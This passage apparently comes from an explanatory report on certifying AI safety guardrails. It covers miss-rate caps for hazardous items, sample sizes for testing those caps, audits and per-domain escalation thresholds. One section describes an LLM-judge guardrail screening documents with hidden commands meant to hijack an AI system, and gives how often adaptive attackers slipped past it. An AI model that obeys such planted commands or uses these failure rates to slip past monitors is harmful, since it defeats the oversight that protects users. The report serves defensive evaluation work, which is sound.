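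A clinical cascade shows how a low overall disagreement rate can hide a high rate for one type of decision. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) used compressed language models to accept or reject findings extracted from patients' records, and escalated doubtful cases to the full-size model. Overall disagreement with the full-size model stayed within a 5% cap, but the full-size model disagreed with 17.4% of one compressed model's rejections. The overall rate stayed low because most decisions were acceptances, where disagreement was less common.

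Lazem and Teahan then set separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject" verdicts. For three of the eleven models, no "reject" threshold could meet the cap, so the cascade escalated all of their "reject" verdicts. Depending on the model, it escalated between 1.1% and 20.2% of all decisions, which is a modest share given that it closed the gap. However, the study counts disagreements with a larger model as errors, and the larger model can also be wrong about the patient.

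When hazards are rare, a first tier that accepts everything can meet even a separate error cap for "safe" verdicts, so the cap has to apply to the hazardous items alone. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) explains, for attacks on AI agents, that such a cap also keeps its meaning when attacks become rarer, whereas a cap on all items becomes easier to meet without any improvement in detection.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, directly limited the share of hazardous items that a judge could miss. Their judge answers only "block" or "allow" and gives no confidence score, so they chose between sets of instructions for the judge instead of between thresholds. They had a model write candidate instructions and used a statistical test to select those that met the limit. From these, they chose the instructions that let through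 the most harmless items.

One test used documents with hidden commands meant to hijack an AI system. With a 10% cap on missed attacks, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge with the chosen instructions, missed 2% of attacks and let through 58% of harmless items. With a 30% cap, it missed 20% and let through 86%. The newer GPT-5.4-mini let through 78% and 89% of harmless items at the same caps. The miss rate on fresh data stayed within the cap in every setting where the method approved a set of instructions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same trade-off in monitors that check for factual errors, which have high false-alarm rates when the cap on misses is strict.

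These caps are loose for a system that handles emergencies. In an experiment that gave adaptive attackers up to 100 attempts each, the strictest instructions still missed no more than 7%, while two sets of instructions from ordinary optimisation reached miss rates of 80%. But Jawad and colleagues stress that this is an experimental result and that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

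### How many hazards a test needs

A cap on misses is useful only if there are enough known hazards to check it. A system that misses 5% of hazards has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 in a row, so 59 hazards without a miss support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of hazards needed for other caps, and the number of random items that would contain that many hazards on average if 1% of items are hazardous.

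| Cap on misses | Hazards needed, with no miss | Random items to label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 2% | 149 | 14,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |

At two minutes an item, labelling 5,900 items takes nearly 200 hours. A good system can still fail the test by bad luck. If its true miss rate is 2%, it has a 30% chance of catching all 59 hazards. Allowing one miss raises the number of hazards needed to 93, or about 9,300 random items.

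Many existing tests are too small to verify strict caps. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if none of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. That may be acceptable for a service that gets a few hundred such prompts a year, but not for one that gets a million.

The problem gets worse when an operator wants a separate guarantee for each kind of hazard. *Available Guardrails* (2026) puts first the question of whether each group has enough data to certify any threshold, since some may not. In *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which concerns AI that checks a safety step in surgery, a group needs at least 22 cases to certify a 10% error cap, even at 90% confidence. The experts had disagreed on only 20 of the development cases, so that group was too small to certify the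 system, whatever the results.

One option is to combine rare groups. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* combines commands and targets with the passwords and other credentials that an AI agent passes to its tools. The guarantee then covers only the combined group, so the system could still do badly on credentials. The safer option, used in the clinical cascade, is to escalate everything in a group that can't be certified.

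Operators can also write their own hazards or reuse ones from past incidents instead of searching for rare ones. They can then reach 59 easily, but the result applies only to hazards like those, and the hazards nobody thought of are the most likely to get through.

### Danger signs, audits and separate thresholds

Operators have to decide what to escalate even before they can certify a threshold. They can use three measures, each of which fails on different items.

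| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory escalation for listed danger signs | Confident mistakes on items with a listed sign | Hazards with no listed sign, or with the sign disguised or left out |
| Random audits of accepted items | A predictable fraction of misses of every kind, including unexpected ones | Most individual misses, and errors that the auditor also makes |
| Separate thresholds by domain | Doubtful verdicts where a miss does the most harm | Confident mistakes, and items in the wrong domain |

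A danger-sign rule is the only one of the three that directly stops a confident mistake, such as the one about the "minor wound". Software can also apply the rule every time, unlike the hospital staff who often failed to call the trauma team for patients who met the criteria. But most of the under-triaged patients in Oslo had normal vital signs, so a list of abnormal ones would have missed them. A long list also fills the queue with false alarms and tires the reviewers.

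Random audits protect few people directly. Suppose the first tier accepts 9,400 items a day, including 5 hazards, and a person audits 100 of them at random. The audit will find a hazard about once every 19 days, while around 90 others get through. Audits are useful mainly because they reveal kinds of error that nobody had listed, which the operator can then add to the danger signs.

Audits are also the only way to find out how many hazards the first tier accepts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking escalated items, however many, cannot put a useful limit on the number of hazards the first tier missed. They also prove that the number of accepted items an auditor must check grows in proportion to the total accepted divided by the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5 hazards remain among the day's 9,400 accepted items, an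 auditor would have to check about 4,200 of them and find none. Checking the most suspicious items first would find familiar hazards sooner, but it couldn't prove that few remain unless the suspicion score was known to be reliable.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain directs reviews to the domains where they prevent the most harm. These thresholds work better when applied to a score that predicts whether the reviewer would improve the verdict, as in Calibrate-Then-Delegate, than to confidence alone. They also depend on first assigning each item to a domain, which is easy to overlook.

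Suppose someone asks the film service for a sad film and adds that it will be the last one they ever watch. A classifier that detects only the film request will apply the film threshold, which sends nothing to a person. If it misassigns 3% of dangerous messages this way, no self-harm threshold, however strict, can catch them. To keep total misses under 5%, the self-harm service could then miss only about 2% of the messages that reach it.

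Testing the self-harm service alone would not reveal the problem, because the misassigned messages never enter its data. The 59 hazards have to come from the unsorted traffic of all four services. For the same reason, the danger-sign rule should run before the domain classifier, and some of the random audits should go to the film service, even though its own errors are hardly worth checking.

The system can also account for doubt about the domain. If there is a 1% chance that a message to the film service is about self-harm, and a 10% chance that such a message signals danger, the chance of danger is 0.1%. At the assumed loss of 5,000 reviews, accepting the message has an expected loss of 5 reviews. Having a person read it takes only one review, so a person should read it.
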